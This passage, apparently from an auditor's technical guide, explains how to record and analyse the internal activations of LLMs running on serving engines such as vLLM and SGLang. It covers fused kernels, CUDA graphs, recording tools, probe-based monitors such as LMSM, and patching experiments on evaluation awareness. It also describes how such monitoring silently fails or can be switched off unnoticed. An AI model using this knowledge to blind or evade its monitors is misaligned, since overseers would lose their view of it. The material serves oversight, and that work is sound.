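Ordinary softmax on all three scores gives weights of 0.259, 0.035 and 0.705. Averaging the values with these weights also gives 31.5.

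The kernel gets the right output without computing those three weights. The weight of 0.259 depends on the second block, and by the time that block arrives, the kernel has multiplied the first block's exponentials into the output and discarded them. If an auditor could stop the kernel after the first block and divide the exponentials by their sum so far, the resulting weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, which are correct for two tokens but wrong for three.

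The same thing happens on a larger scale with a real prompt. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), designed for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, computes scores in tiles of 128 by 128 and keeps them in on-chip memory. One head's full matrix for 16,384 tokens would consist of 16,384 such tiles, but the kernel reuses the space, so the whole matrix is never in memory at once. A kernel can also skip the tiles that the mask would set entirely to zero, as Dao's does. For long prompts, that is about half of them.

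The kernel writes out only its output and, in Dao's algorithm, one more number per row. The output takes 4 MiB per head, compared with 512 MiB for the pattern. The extra number is L = m + log ℓ, which training software uses to compute gradients. In the worked example, L is 3 + log 1.418 = 3.349. Anyone who has L can recover the final weight for a score s as e^(s − L), so a score of 2 gives e^(2 − 3.349) = 0.259. A serving kernel may not return L, but an auditor can recompute it from the stored queries and keys. Research tools can also make the kernel export its larger weights as it runs. Recomputing the weights for a generated token takes much less computation than for a prompt, because each new token adds only one row per head. At 16,384 tokens, those rows take 32 MiB across all 1,024 heads.

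The numbers inside the kernel also differ between versions. According to *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026), FlashAttention-4 keeps an old maximum until a new score exceeds it by more than a set threshold. With a threshold above 1, it would keep 2 as the maximum in the example, and the sum would end at 3.85 instead of 1.418, but the output would be the same.

*MpFA* (2026), a lower-precision kernel, combines the division by √d with the exponential. It computes a power of two directly from the raw product of query and key, so the scaled score of 2 is never available for an auditor to inspect.

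### Shared memory, shared batches and several GPUs

Even a value that reaches main memory may not stay there long, because engines reuse the space as soon as no later step needs the value. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes a design in which all the recorded pieces of a model share one pool of memory for a given input size. If an auditor's code saves a reference to the residual stream after each layer of a 32-layer model, instead of copying the numbers, it may hold 32 references to the same space, all showing whatever the engine wrote there last.

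The array may also contain other people's text. Under *continuous batching*, the engine assembles a new batch for every pass through the model, mixing prompts with requests that are already generating, and stacks all their tokens in one array. If a 1,000-token prompt shares a pass with 24 requests that are each generating one token, the residual stream has 1,024 rows. Without the engine's list of which rows belong to which request, an auditor can't attribute the values and may copy customers' data that he has no right to see. Some rows may belong to no request, because SGLang pads a batch up to the nearest size for which it has a recording, and the padded rows go through most of the model like real ones.

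A long prompt may pass through the model in several chunks, so its activations arrive at different times. If the prompt begins like an earlier one, the engine may reuse the stored keys and values for the shared part instead of running the model on it again. This is called *prefix caching*, and it means the new request produces no residual stream for those tokens. An auditor testing 2,000 prompts that share a system prompt would run into this immediately unless the provider switches prefix caching off.

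Splitting a model across GPUs scatters values that the exported graph shows in one place. With four GPUs, the usual method gives each one 8 of the example model's 32 attention heads and a quarter of each feed-forward matrix. Each GPU computes part of what the attention block adds to the residual stream. If the four parts of one number are 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the block adds 0.7. No GPU has that total until the GPUs exchange and sum their parts, so an auditor who reads the first GPU's value before then gets 0.5.

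On several recent NVIDIA GPUs, vLLM's optimisation level O2 fuses this sum with the addition to the residual stream and the normalisation after it, so the 0.7 never reaches memory. Subtracting the stream before the addition from the stream after it should recover the number, but bfloat16 can round a small contribution away, leaving a difference of zero. A safer method is to recompute the block's contribution from the heads' outputs, which the engine writes to memory before multiplying them by the output matrix.

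### Why a hook may never fire

An auditor usually reads internal values by attaching a hook, a piece of Python code that runs when the program reaches a chosen part of the model. CUDA graphs interfere with hooks because the engine stops running the Python program.

Engineers use CUDA graphs because starting each kernel from Python is slow. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) reports an overhead of 100 to 300 microseconds per launch of its attention kernel. In a model with 32 layers, that adds about 3 to 10 milliseconds per generated token for attention alone. To avoid this overhead, vLLM records the kernel launches on dummy requests when it starts up, then replays them for real requests without running the Python code.

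A hook's effect depends on when the auditor attaches it and what it does. A hook attached after the recording does nothing. If he attaches it beforehand and it only adds 1 to a counter, it runs only during the recording, so the counter doesn't change over the next thousand customer requests. If it saves activations to a Python list, they will be from the dummy requests. These have the right shape and look plausible, so an auditor could analyse them without noticing the mistake.

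If the hook copies the activations to the computer's ordinary memory, the recording fails because, according to NVIDIA's *Capture Failures*, it can't include any step that makes the CPU wait for the GPU's results. This failure is easier to deal with because it produces an error message. The silent failures listed in NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors* include hooks that don't fire, CPU code that doesn't run on replay, and outputs that the next replay overwrites. NVIDIA's *Quick Checklist* says that with one of PyTorch's functions for making CUDA graphs, only hooks on the outermost module fire, so hooks on the example model's 32 layers wouldn't work, though a hook on the whole model would.

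Copying data from one place on the GPU to another is GPU work, so the copy can be recorded and run on every replay. The destination must keep the same memory address, because the recording stores addresses. NVIDIA's *PyTorch CUDA Graph Integration* tells programmers to update the numbers at that address and never substitute a new array. The auditor's software must also collect each copy before the next replay overwrites it.

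Some hooks work for only part of a conversation, which is harder to notice. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* describes a default mode with two kinds of recording. When every request in a batch is generating tokens, the engine can replay the whole model as one recording. For batches that contain prompts, it replays the model in pieces and runs attention outside the recordings. Code inside the attention step could therefore run while the engine processes the prompt and be skipped while it generates the answer. If no recording fits a batch, vLLM runs it without one. A hook that worked only then would sample only unusual batches. The auditor can catch both problems by comparing the number of tokens that reached the hook with the engine's own count.

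Ordinary hooks work if the provider switches off compilation and CUDA graphs, but the model then runs much more slowly. In LMSYS's tests of SGLang with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, prompts were read 1.93 times as fast with a full CUDA graph recording as with eager execution. Blum and colleagues tested two research tools that run eagerly, NNsight and TransformerLens, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Changing the activations of one layer raised the average wait between output tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, compared with ordinary vLLM. Their own system made the same kind of change inside the recording and raised the wait by 1.2%. Reading or changing a layer therefore adds little delay, and most of the slowdown comes from running the model outside the recording.

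SGLang also lets a developer mark a function so that the recording stops before it and resumes after it. Ordinary Python then runs at that point on every pass. LMSYS used such breaks for steps like attention and still processed prompts 1.70 times as fast as with eager execution. An auditor who needs to record values at only a few points could ask for breaks there and avoid slowing down the whole model. More breaks would presumably slow the model more.

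### Matching kernels to the source code

To find out which of the graph's values pass through a kernel, an auditor has to match the kernel with the operations it came from. For a PyTorch model, the auditor can do this by combining the compiler's logs, its provenance records and a profiler trace.

The first place to look is the compiler's logs. PyTorch can save the graph before and after its final round of graph passes, along with the code it generates from the result. An operation in the first graph that is missing from the second has been merged, replaced or deleted. The saved files also include a script that runs the graph on dummy inputs, so the auditor can try the compiler's version without the rest of the serving software.

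Provenance records link the graphs to the kernels. PyTorch's *TorchInductor and AOTInductor Provenance Tracking* (2025) describes a setting that makes the compiler keep these links. A viewer shows the original graph, the rewritten graph and the generated code side by side, and highlights corresponding parts. It can also show the lines of source code that each kernel came from. When the model calls the same kernel more than once, a number after the kernel's name distinguishes the calls.

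A profiler trace shows which kernels ran, in what order and for how long. By default, PyTorch's compiler gives its Triton kernels a generic name, so the names aren't much help. PyTorch's *TorchInductor GPU Profiling* describes a setting that produces names such as `triton_poi_fused_cat_155`, which includes the fused operation. During CUDA graph replay, the trace still lists kernels but no Python calls. The auditor can make a second trace with CUDA graphs switched off and match the two by the order of the kernels.

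Suppose a trace of the example model contains one kernel that adds to the residual stream and then normalises it, and the engine launches this kernel 64 times per pass. The model has 65 normalisations, and all but the first follow an addition, so 64 launches is the expected count. The first launch comes after the attention block in layer 0, the second after the feed-forward block in layer 0, and so on. The 25th launch therefore adds the output of layer 12's attention block. An auditor can match a launch to its layer only by using the launch order or the numbered calls.

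XLA, the compiler that JAX uses, keeps similar information. Each instruction in its intermediate representation can carry the name of the original operation and the source file and line. XLA can also save the program before and after its passes. When it fuses instructions, each one can keep its own label, but a profile shows the fused kernel under a single name.

The match between kernels and operations is often not one to one:

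- **Several operations, one kernel.** PyTorch's compiler originally kept the sources of a fused kernel as an unordered set. PyTorch's *Track exact origin_node on best effort basis* points out that with several outputs, nobody could easily tell which output came from which operation. The compiler now records the exact source where it can.
- **One operation, several kernels.** For long texts in small batches, the attention step that Ringlein and colleagues built divides each row among several copies of a kernel. A second kernel then combines the partial results.
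- **Different kernels, one name.** Two graphs can produce kernels with the same name, and the profiler used to add their times together. PyTorch's *Add more debug information for Inductor* put the number of the graph into the profile to separate them.
- **Kernels from elsewhere.** The provenance viewer covers kernels that the compiler generates. vLLM's attention usually comes from separate libraries, and an answer on PyTorch's forum, *Where is bmm source code?*, suspects that large matrix multiplications go to cuBLAS.

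The last gap is the largest, because matrix multiplications use nearly all of the example model's weights. The four multiplications in each layer have different sizes, so the auditor can identify each one if the trace includes array sizes. The merged query, key and value matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 6,144, the output matrix turns 4,096 into 4,096, the gate and up matrix turns 4,096 into 28,672, and the down matrix turns 14,336 into 4,096.

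He can then check the match numerically. If the compiler has recorded exactly which operation a kernel came from, the kernel's output should equal that operation's output in the original graph, apart from rounding. Running both versions on the same prompt and comparing a few arrays would expose a wrong match, such as mistaking layer 11 for layer 12.

### Four groups of internal values

Once he knows what the engine does, an auditor can sort the values on his list by what it would take to get them.

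| Group | Values in the example model |
|---|---|
| Readable as served | The residual stream after each addition; merged queries, keys and values; the outputs of the heads; the logits of the latest token |
| Readable if fusion is broken | The normalised vector before rounding; the output of the ReLU-like function; the attention block's contribution, when the engine fuses the sum across GPUs |
| Only recomputable | The attention pattern; logits for earlier tokens in the prompt; the residual stream of a cached beginning |
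| Not defined in the served model | The normalised vector times its weights, after folding; scaled scores in a kernel like MpFA; unrounded activations in an 8-bit model |

The first group is large. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods for reading or changing model internals and chose a set of access points that covers all of them. They say the model already writes the values at these points to memory, except for the attention scores. But they tested an older release of vLLM on A100 GPUs, and newer fusions may have removed some of the values. They also acknowledge that reading certain intermediate activations breaks a fusion and slows the model. "Readable" here means only that a value reaches main memory, so the auditor still needs a copying step that works under CUDA graph replay.

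For the second group, the provider has to run the fused operations as separate kernels. The arithmetic is nearly the same, but separating them can change the rounding, which occasionally changes the output.

The attention pattern belongs in the third group because the served kernel never holds the whole pattern at once, so splitting the kernel wouldn't expose it. The auditor has to use the queries and keys to compute the pattern separately, or the provider has to substitute a different attention kernel. A recomputed pattern is good evidence if multiplying it by the values reproduces the served output.

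The fourth group causes the most confusion because the auditor's software may return a number anyway. For example, it can read unrounded activations from a 16-bit copy of an 8-bit model. An auditor who reports such a number should name the copy it came from and not present it as a measurement of the model that customers use.

A value can change groups when the provider changes its hardware or settings. On a single GPU, the attention block's contribution can normally be read from the model as served, because the multiplication by the output matrix writes it to memory. On four GPUs with the fused sum, it moves to the second group. The auditor should recheck the classification after every update.

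## Recording internal values while the model serves requests

An auditor who knows which values reach GPU memory still has to copy them out before the engine overwrites them, and label each copy with the request, token and layer it came from. Recording tools do this by rewriting the model, attaching Python code to it, extending the serving engine, or compiling the copying step into the model. The last method is the newest and can record from the optimised model with little slowdown.

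### Rewrites, hooks and plug-ins

TransformerLens, a research library, replaces the model's code with its own version of a transformer, with built-in recording points. An auditor can load published weights into it and read almost any value, including the attention pattern, so it is a good way to explore an open model. But these values are poor evidence about a model in service, because TransformerLens's code doesn't reproduce the fused operations and rounding of the serving software.

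PyTorch's hooks work with the provider's existing model code. A hook receives only what enters or leaves a named module, so it can read the residual stream after layer 12 but not the attention pattern, which has no module of its own. NNsight, a Python library for reading and changing internal values, can also reach values inside a module. Hooks and NNsight both normally need eager execution. Blum and colleagues found that NNsight and TransformerLens processed 85% to 99.8% fewer tokens per second than ordinary vLLM on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, depending on the task. They ran TransformerLens only once, so its figures are less certain.

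Plug-ins add recording to an engine that already serves models quickly. With vLLM-Lens, from the UK AI Security Institute, an auditor specifies in each request which layers to record. The plug-in attaches hooks inside vLLM's worker processes and uses the engine's list of token boundaries to separate each request's activations from the rest of the shared batch. It then compresses the activations without loss and returns them with the answer. It also works on models spread over many machines. On 16 GPUs, it ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with the trillion-weight model Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes.

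vLLM-Lens's developers compared it with other tools on 1,000 answers from OPT-30B, an older open model from Meta, recording one layer's residual stream at every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's Transformers library, 10.6 times faster than NNsight's version for vLLM and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. Much of this gap comes from the underlying engine, since the developers estimate that the Transformers library is about ten times slower than vLLM anyway. Their comparison with vLLM alone is more useful to an auditor because it isolates the overhead of recording, which was about 20%.

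The developers caution that the benchmark may have favoured vLLM-Lens, because they had tuned it on the same computing cluster. They also report a provisional test in which a newer version of NNsight matched its speed on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. vLLM-Lens covers only the residual stream, so an auditor who needs queries, keys or values from inside a feed-forward block has to extend it or use another tool.

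*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a November version of IBM's vLLM Hook that can save the residual stream or the queries and keys. By default, the tool puts the copying step into the engine's CUDA graphs, so it doesn't need eager execution.

Storing the queries and keys, then recomputing the attention patterns later, takes far less space than storing the patterns. For a 16,384-token prompt, the example model's queries take 4 GiB across all layers and its keys take 1 GiB, while the patterns take 512 GiB. The auditor should ask for the queries and keys after they have been rotated by position, because the attention step multiplies the rotated versions. Many audits need even less data. In one sample configuration for detecting *prompt injection* (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads), vLLM Hook saves only the last token's query and recomputes attention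 for 41 chosen heads.

### Copying without stopping the model

Sending data from the GPU to the computer's main memory is slow, and a simple hook makes the model wait until the transfer finishes. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, present a library called DMI-Lib that separates the two jobs. It works as follows:

1. Before the engine records its CUDA graphs, DMI-Lib inserts a *capture point* into the model's code. The capture point passes the array on unchanged and launches a small copying program on the GPU. The recording includes this launch, so every replay repeats it.
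2. The copying program writes the array to a reserved area of GPU memory called a *ring buffer*, which starts again from the beginning when it reaches the end. The engine can then reuse the original space.
3. When the copy is complete, the program writes a 64-byte note with the copy's location and length to memory that the CPU can check cheaply.
4. A separate CPU thread watches for these notes and moves finished copies to main memory in batches. The GPU continues with the model in the meantime.
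5. DMI-Lib matches each copy with an entry in a list that it prepared before the pass, which gives the request IDs, token positions and array shape. It then divides the array by request and can store the pieces in a database.

Suppose the example model is generating one token for each of 25 requests. Recording the residual stream after all 32 layers adds 6.6 MB to the buffer per pass, so a 2 GB buffer holds about 300 passes. A single prompt of 1,000 tokens adds 262 MB, so seven or eight such prompts fill the buffer. Recording is hardest while the model processes prompts, because it handles many tokens at once.

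Yu and colleagues first tested DMI-Lib on fixed sets of prompts with the Transformers library. They put seven capture points in every layer, for a total of 224 in Llama-3.1-8B. DMI-Lib's overhead averaged 3.6%, compared with 46.9% for PyTorch hooks and 62.3% for NNsight. In another test, they recorded only the residual stream and the logits. The Transformers library's built-in option for returning these values ran out of memory at a batch size of 64 because it kept them all on the GPU until the batch finished.

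The GPU-side copy accounts for most of DMI-Lib's advantage. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with Python-style hooks in a smaller test, the overhead on generating a token rose from 5.05% to 63.67%. Nearly all of the increase came from slower model computation, which no longer benefited from CUDA graphs.

Another test used DMI-Lib to record the residual stream after every layer while vLLM served live requests. At up to 16 requests per second, recording added less than 10% to the time per output token. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. The test went up to 256 requests per second, but the 10% figure doesn't cover rates above 16.

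vLLM Hook did badly in the same test. Even at one request per second, the median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM. But Yu and colleagues tested an early version that stopped the model for every copy and prevented CUDA graph replay. The result doesn't apply to the November version, whose cost Ko and colleagues describe only as "a small decoding overhead". An auditor who plans to use it should measure the cost himself.

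DMI-Lib slows down sharply when it produces data faster than the connection to main memory can transfer it. With 325 capture points, including the attention patterns, its overhead when processing prompts was between 574.9% and 725.9%, compared with up to 807.0% for PyTorch hooks. A bigger ring buffer only delayed the slowdown. To record the attention patterns, Yu and colleagues had to replace the fused attention kernel with an eager version that writes them to memory.

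When the buffer is nearly full, DMI-Lib by default makes the model wait so no data is lost. It can instead stop recording some requests, which reduced the overhead in one overloaded run from 692.0% to 55.8%. The user can have it skip the newest requests first or protect requests that match a rule. For a fixed set of test prompts, an auditor should choose the default and accept the delay. For a sample of live traffic, skipping the newest requests would introduce bias because the gaps would fall in the busiest periods. Picking requests at random in advance and protecting those is better.

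### Keeping only the large attention weights

ORIGAMI, a system by Blum and colleagues, also compiles recording into vLLM's CUDA graphs. It can report attention weights as well. Fused attention never writes these weights to memory, so ORIGAMI replaces the attention kernel with a modified one, *FlashInspect*, which keeps only the weights above a threshold that the user sets.

FlashInspect relies on the running sum in online softmax. As each block of scores arrives, the kernel divides each exponential in the block by the sum so far to get each token's provisional share of the attention. Later blocks add to the sum, so this share can only fall, and the kernel can safely discard any token whose share is already below the threshold. After the last block, a second kernel computes the final weights of the remaining candidates and removes any that have dropped below the threshold.

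In the earlier example, the scores were 2 and 0 in the first block and 3 in the second. With a threshold of 0.3, FlashInspect would treat them like this:

| Score | Share when first seen | Candidate? | Final weight | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | Yes | 0.259 | No |
| 0 | 0.12 | No | 0.035 | No |
| 3 | 0.705 | Yes | 0.705 | Yes |

The threshold also limits how many weights the kernel can report. The weights for one query are positive and add up to 1, so if k of them are at least τ, then kτ ≤ 1 and k ≤ 1/τ. A threshold of 0.01 therefore allows at most 100 weights per query, however long the prompt is. For a prompt of 16,384 tokens in the example model, that is at most 1.7 billion weights across all heads, compared with 275 billion in the full patterns.

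The list of candidates can be longer than this, because tokens in the first blocks start with large shares, so Blum and colleagues give it 16 times the space. If the list still overflows, FlashInspect marks the request's output as incomplete. They never saw this happen, but an auditor should save the mark with the data.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect added 4.9% to the average wait between output tokens, while recomputing the attention weights added 22.7%. This makes FlashInspect worth using if the auditor is looking for heads that concentrate on a few tokens, but it doesn't help with attention that is spread thinly. If a token gives 0.001 of its attention to each of 1,000 earlier tokens, a threshold of 0.01 removes all of these weights, and the record is empty even though the head was averaging over the whole text. FlashInspect also can't yet select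 weights by token position, so an auditor still needs the queries and keys to measure how much attention the system prompt received.

ORIGAMI can analyse values on the GPU and export only the results, such as a probe's score. It reduced throughput by an average of 1.84% across nine published methods for reading or changing internals. Sparse autoencoders slow serving down more because they are large networks themselves. Running one on a single layer increased the wait between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and running them on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%.

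An operator can switch one of these programs on or off in microseconds without interrupting the service, whereas restarting vLLM with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 28 seconds. A provider can therefore run a computationally heavy recording for an hour and then remove it. Someone could also switch the recording off without causing an outage that others would notice, so the auditor should ask for a log of when these programs are switched on and off.

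### Comparing the costs

| Tool | What it can read | Reported cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Nearly everything, in rewritten code | 443% longer wait between tokens | vLLM |
| PyTorch hooks | Inputs and outputs of modules | 46.9% | Transformers library |
| NNsight | Also values inside modules | 62.3%; 154% longer wait between tokens | Transformers library; vLLM |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | About 20% | vLLM |
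| vLLM Hook v1 | Residual stream, queries and keys | "Small" | vLLM |
| DMI-Lib | Any array in the PyTorch code; attention patterns only with eager attention | 3.6%; under 10% per output token in light live traffic | Transformers library; vLLM |
| ORIGAMI | Set points in each layer, and attention weights above a threshold | 1.84% of throughput; 4.9% longer wait for attention weights | vLLM |

These percentages are not a fair basis for ranking the tools. NNsight's two figures differ because they come from different tasks and because vLLM, even without recording, is much faster than the Transformers library. The amount of recorded data also differs. DMI-Lib's 3.6% is for exporting seven values per layer in full, while several of ORIGAMI's programs keep their results on the GPU or return only a score. The tools' developers also ran most of these tests themselves. An auditor can measure the overhead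 in his own case by asking the provider to run the same prompts on the serving hardware with recording off and then on.

The order of magnitude is still informative. A provider who says that recording would make the service unusable may be right about Python hooks or full attention patterns. The claim is hard to defend for the residual stream now that several groups have recorded it inside a compiled model for a few per cent. (A capture point can itself change the output slightly, which matters when the auditor compares the recorded model with the deployed one.)

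### Deciding how much to keep

Storage is usually a tighter limit than speed. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, give a simple formula for the number of values to store:

tokens × width × layers × kinds of activation

The example model's residual stream takes up 256 KiB per token, so recording it for a million tokens requires 262 GB. Also recording the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks would triple this.

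Research projects sometimes save activations on a very large scale. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a run that recorded activations from one layer of the trillion-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder. The compressed data took up about 33 TB. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines needed about six hours. The engineers left out support for CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up generation, because they only needed the model to read existing text.

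An audit can manage with much less if it records in stages. Suppose the example model serves 100 million tokens a day. The options are:

| What to record | Storage per day |
|---|---|
| All 32 layers, every request | 26.2 TB |
| Four layers, every request | 3.3 TB |
| Four layers, 1% of requests | 33 GB |
| One 4-byte probe score per token, every request | 0.4 GB |

The auditor first has to find out which layers are useful. He can run his 2,000 test prompts on a separate copy of the model and save the internal values from all 32 layers, but only at the last token of each prompt, which takes 524 MB. He can then train probes on this data to find which layers carry the information he is looking for, and he might choose the best four.

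The auditor then needs a random sample of real requests, if the provider and the law allow him to see them. The sample has to be large enough to include rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of requests, the chance of missing it in n random requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 requests, a sample of 2,995 gives a 95% chance of catching it. Conversations in one of the datasets that Yu and colleagues used averaged 760 tokens, including the answer. At that length, 100 million tokens a day is about 132,000 requests, and a 1% sample contains about 1,300. Three days of sampling would give a 98% chance of catching the behaviour and fill about 98 GB.

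A probe running on the GPU can score every request as the model serves it. The auditor can save the text of 1,000 high-scoring requests and rerun them on a separate copy of the model, recording all 32 layers, which takes about 199 GB of storage. The auditor also needs to rerun some low-scoring requests to tell how much the probe misses. The second run may not reproduce the first exactly, because the numbers in a forward pass can depend slightly on which other requests share the batch.

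### Recordings that look right but aren't

A recording can be wrong even when it has the right shape and plausible values. In *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), Zhang, Ruan and colleagues measured several ways this can happen. Their system, LMSM, reads activations in vLLM while the model writes an answer, and withholds the answer if a probe or another internal tool detects harmful content. An error in the recording can therefore make LMSM release a harmful answer or block a harmless one.

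**Recorded values can be assigned to the wrong request.** Under continuous batching, a row of the batch can switch from one user's request to another's. LMSM files everything it records under the request's ID and starts each new request with an empty record. Zhang and colleagues tested these precautions by filing the data by row instead, leaving it uncleared between requests, and submitting 852 prompts twice each. With a policy that checked every new token but had no way to detect the mix-up, 904 of the 1,704 decisions changed. The altered system released 878 answers that the intact system had refused to release, all to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

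With the precautions in place, they found no misassigned data in 37,488 requests. An auditor's recording needs the same protection even though it doesn't block anything. If a probe's scores are matched to the wrong prompts, a working probe may look useless, or the auditor may conclude that the model recognised a test it was never given.

**The engine can load a version of the model without the capture points.** vLLM saves compiled graphs and reuses them when the settings match. If those settings don't cover recording, vLLM may load a graph compiled before the auditor's tool was installed. The model then answers normally, but the tool records nothing. LMSM adds its recording settings to the comparison, so vLLM has to compile a new graph.

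**The buffer can hold old values.** If a copy fails, a program that reads the buffer will find the values from the previous pass. LMSM's capture operation writes the number of the current step next to the activations, so software that finds 500 at step 501 can detect that the copy didn't run. Zhang and colleagues removed the capture from 384 requests and dropped a single observation from another 32. LMSM detected the failure in all 416 and released only a fixed refusal.

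**A missing record does not always mean that a probe failed.** An answer may finish before the probe was due to run. LMSM distinguishes between checks that ran, checks that the request never reached, and checks that failed. An auditor's data needs the same distinction, because treating all three as "nothing found" would make the model look safer than the evidence supports. Prefix caching also leaves gaps. LMSM avoids them by reading the prompt only at its last token, which vLLM always computes.

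**Recorded values can be labeled with the wrong token position.** If an engine processes a 1,000-token prompt in chunks of 512, the third row of the second chunk belongs to token 515, but a tool that restarts its count with each chunk would label it token 3. Goodfire had to combine positions within chunks with the engine's records to avoid this error. It also found that some of SGLang's internal fields change meaning between prompt processing and generation.

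These checks don't have to slow the service much. In compiled vLLM, LMSM kept at least 96.4% of normal throughput, while the same kind of policy with a Python hook kept 35% to 49%. But LMSM records one activation per policy and doesn't support models split across several GPUs, so it can't yet check a recording of the largest models.

Recording tools can also have bugs. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) announces interp-engine, a tool based on vLLM that offers 34 recording points with the same names in every supported model. Its developers compared its results on more than 50 models with those of other tools, and found and helped fix several incorrect outputs in the other tools. An auditor should therefore check at least a few recorded arrays with a second tool.

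The auditor can test the whole recording chain by mixing known prompts into a busy stream of requests. He first records each prompt alone on a separate copy of the model, then compares those activations with the ones recorded under load. A vector from the busy run should be closest to the one for the same token and layer of the same prompt, though the two may not be identical. When Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompt twice, their probe policies reached different decisions on 0.8% to 6.3% of the pairs, because the two copies shared batches with different requests. vLLM's batch-invariant mode removes this effect but slows the server somewhat. In another test with this mode on, all 5,964 pairs agreed. The mode doesn't work with every model, so the auditor may have to set a tolerance by running the same prompt several times.

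Counting the recorded vectors catches gaps that comparing a few of them would miss. If the example model reads a 1,000-token prompt and writes 200 tokens, it processes 1,199 tokens, because it doesn't process the last token it writes. With 32 layers, there should be 38,368 vectors. A lower count means some are missing, perhaps because of the prefix cache. A higher count may mean the engine ran ahead and computed tokens it never sent to the user. vLLM-Lens trims these extra activations, but an auditor using another tool may have to remove them manually.

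## Running experiments without handing over the weights

An auditor who wants to change internal values as well as record them has to run experiments on the model. A developer who won't hand over the weights can still allow this by running the auditor's experiments on its own machines. Both sides take a risk, because the results can reveal parts of the model to the auditor, and the experiments can reveal to the developer what the auditor is testing for.

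A common experiment of this kind is *activation patching*, which takes an internal value from one run and puts it into another. In the hand-worked network, the inputs (1, 3) give unit values of (0, 4) and an output of 2, while the inputs (3, 1) give unit values of (5, 4) and an output of 17. Putting unit A's value of 5 into the run on (1, 3) changes the output to 3 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 17. Patching unit B's value changes nothing, because it is 4 in both runs. Unit A therefore accounts for the whole difference between the two outputs.

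### From the auditor's computer to the host's GPUs

NNsight can send an experiment like this to a model on someone else's computers. The server side is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a Northeastern University service that keeps large models loaded for researchers to share. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, in which an experiment is an *intervention graph*, a small computation graph that connects to the model's own graph. A *getter* carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a *setter* carries a value back.

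An experiment goes through these steps:

1. The auditor writes a few lines of Python that refer to parts of the model by name, and marks the values he wants back with `.save()`.
2. NNsight records these lines as a graph instead of running them. It can check the shapes with fake tensors, so the auditor finds many mistakes before sending anything.
3. NNsight writes the graph to a text format called JSON and sends it to NDIF.
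4. NDIF passes the request to the first of the model's *shards*, the pieces into which it divides a model too large for one GPU. That shard forwards the request to the others.
5. Every shard receives the whole graph but holds only its own slice of the weights. The shards run the model together and carry out the auditor's operations at the points he named.
6. The first shard gathers the saved values and puts them in a store, and NNsight downloads them from there.

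The connections can't form a loop. For example, an experiment can't read the residual stream after layer 20 and write it back at layer 12 of the same run, because the value at layer 20 depends on what happens at layer 12. The auditor would need one run to read the value and another to write it.

### A patching experiment on the example model

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the example model's residual stream after layer 12 carries information about being tested. He writes one prompt that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and ends both with "Is this a test? Answer:". The output score is the logit for "Yes" as the next token. He sends three prompts in one batch: the test prompt, the ordinary prompt, and a copy of the ordinary prompt to patch. Without the steps that only handle formats, the intervention graph has five nodes:

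| Node | What it takes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Select | The stream after layer 12, through a getter | The test prompt's vector at the last token (4,096 numbers) |
| Replace | The stream after layer 12, through a getter, and the selected vector | The same stream with the vector written into the copy's last token; a setter passes it to layer 13 |
| Select | The logits, through a getter | The score for "Yes" on the ordinary prompt |
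| Select | The logits, through a getter | The score for "Yes" on the patched copy |
| Subtract | The two scores | The change in the score, which the auditor saves |

If "Yes" scores 1.5 on the ordinary prompt and 4.0 on the patched copy, the auditor receives only the difference, 2.5. To judge whether that is large, he also needs to ask for the test prompt's own score. If it is 5.0, the patch accounts for 2.5 of the 3.5 points between the prompts, or 71%. As with a probe, the effect could still come from the prompts' topic or style rather than from the model recognising a test.

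The host has the text of all the prompts, the layer and token the auditor chose, the word "Yes" and the result, which is much more than the auditor gets back. Anyone at the developer who reads the request can tell what he is investigating.

Doing the calculation on the host also greatly reduces data transfer. Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, sends the residual stream to the user, who changes it and sends it back. For a 1,000-token prompt in the example model, this transfers 8.2 MB each way. Patching 1,000 pairs of prompts at each of the 32 layers this way would transfer 524 GB. That would take about 2.4 hours at 60 MB per second, the speed of the connection Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used to compare the systems. If the host does the calculation, it returns only 32,000 numbers, or 128 KB, for the same experiment.

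### What a graph allows the developer to check

An explicit graph suits an audit because the developer can inspect it before running it. The five nodes above list everything the experiment reads and changes. A developer could write a program that accepts only permitted operations, such as selecting, replacing and subtracting, and refuses any graph that reads the weights. A host could also use fake tensors, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present as a debugging aid, to work out the size of each saved value in advance and confirm that this experiment returns one number rather than 4,096.

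The graph also serves as a record of the experiment. Both sides can keep the file and put its hash in the audit report, so nobody can later dispute which experiment the developer ran. The auditor can send the same file again to test another checkpoint, such as the last one before safety training, as long as that checkpoint still has the parts named in the graph.

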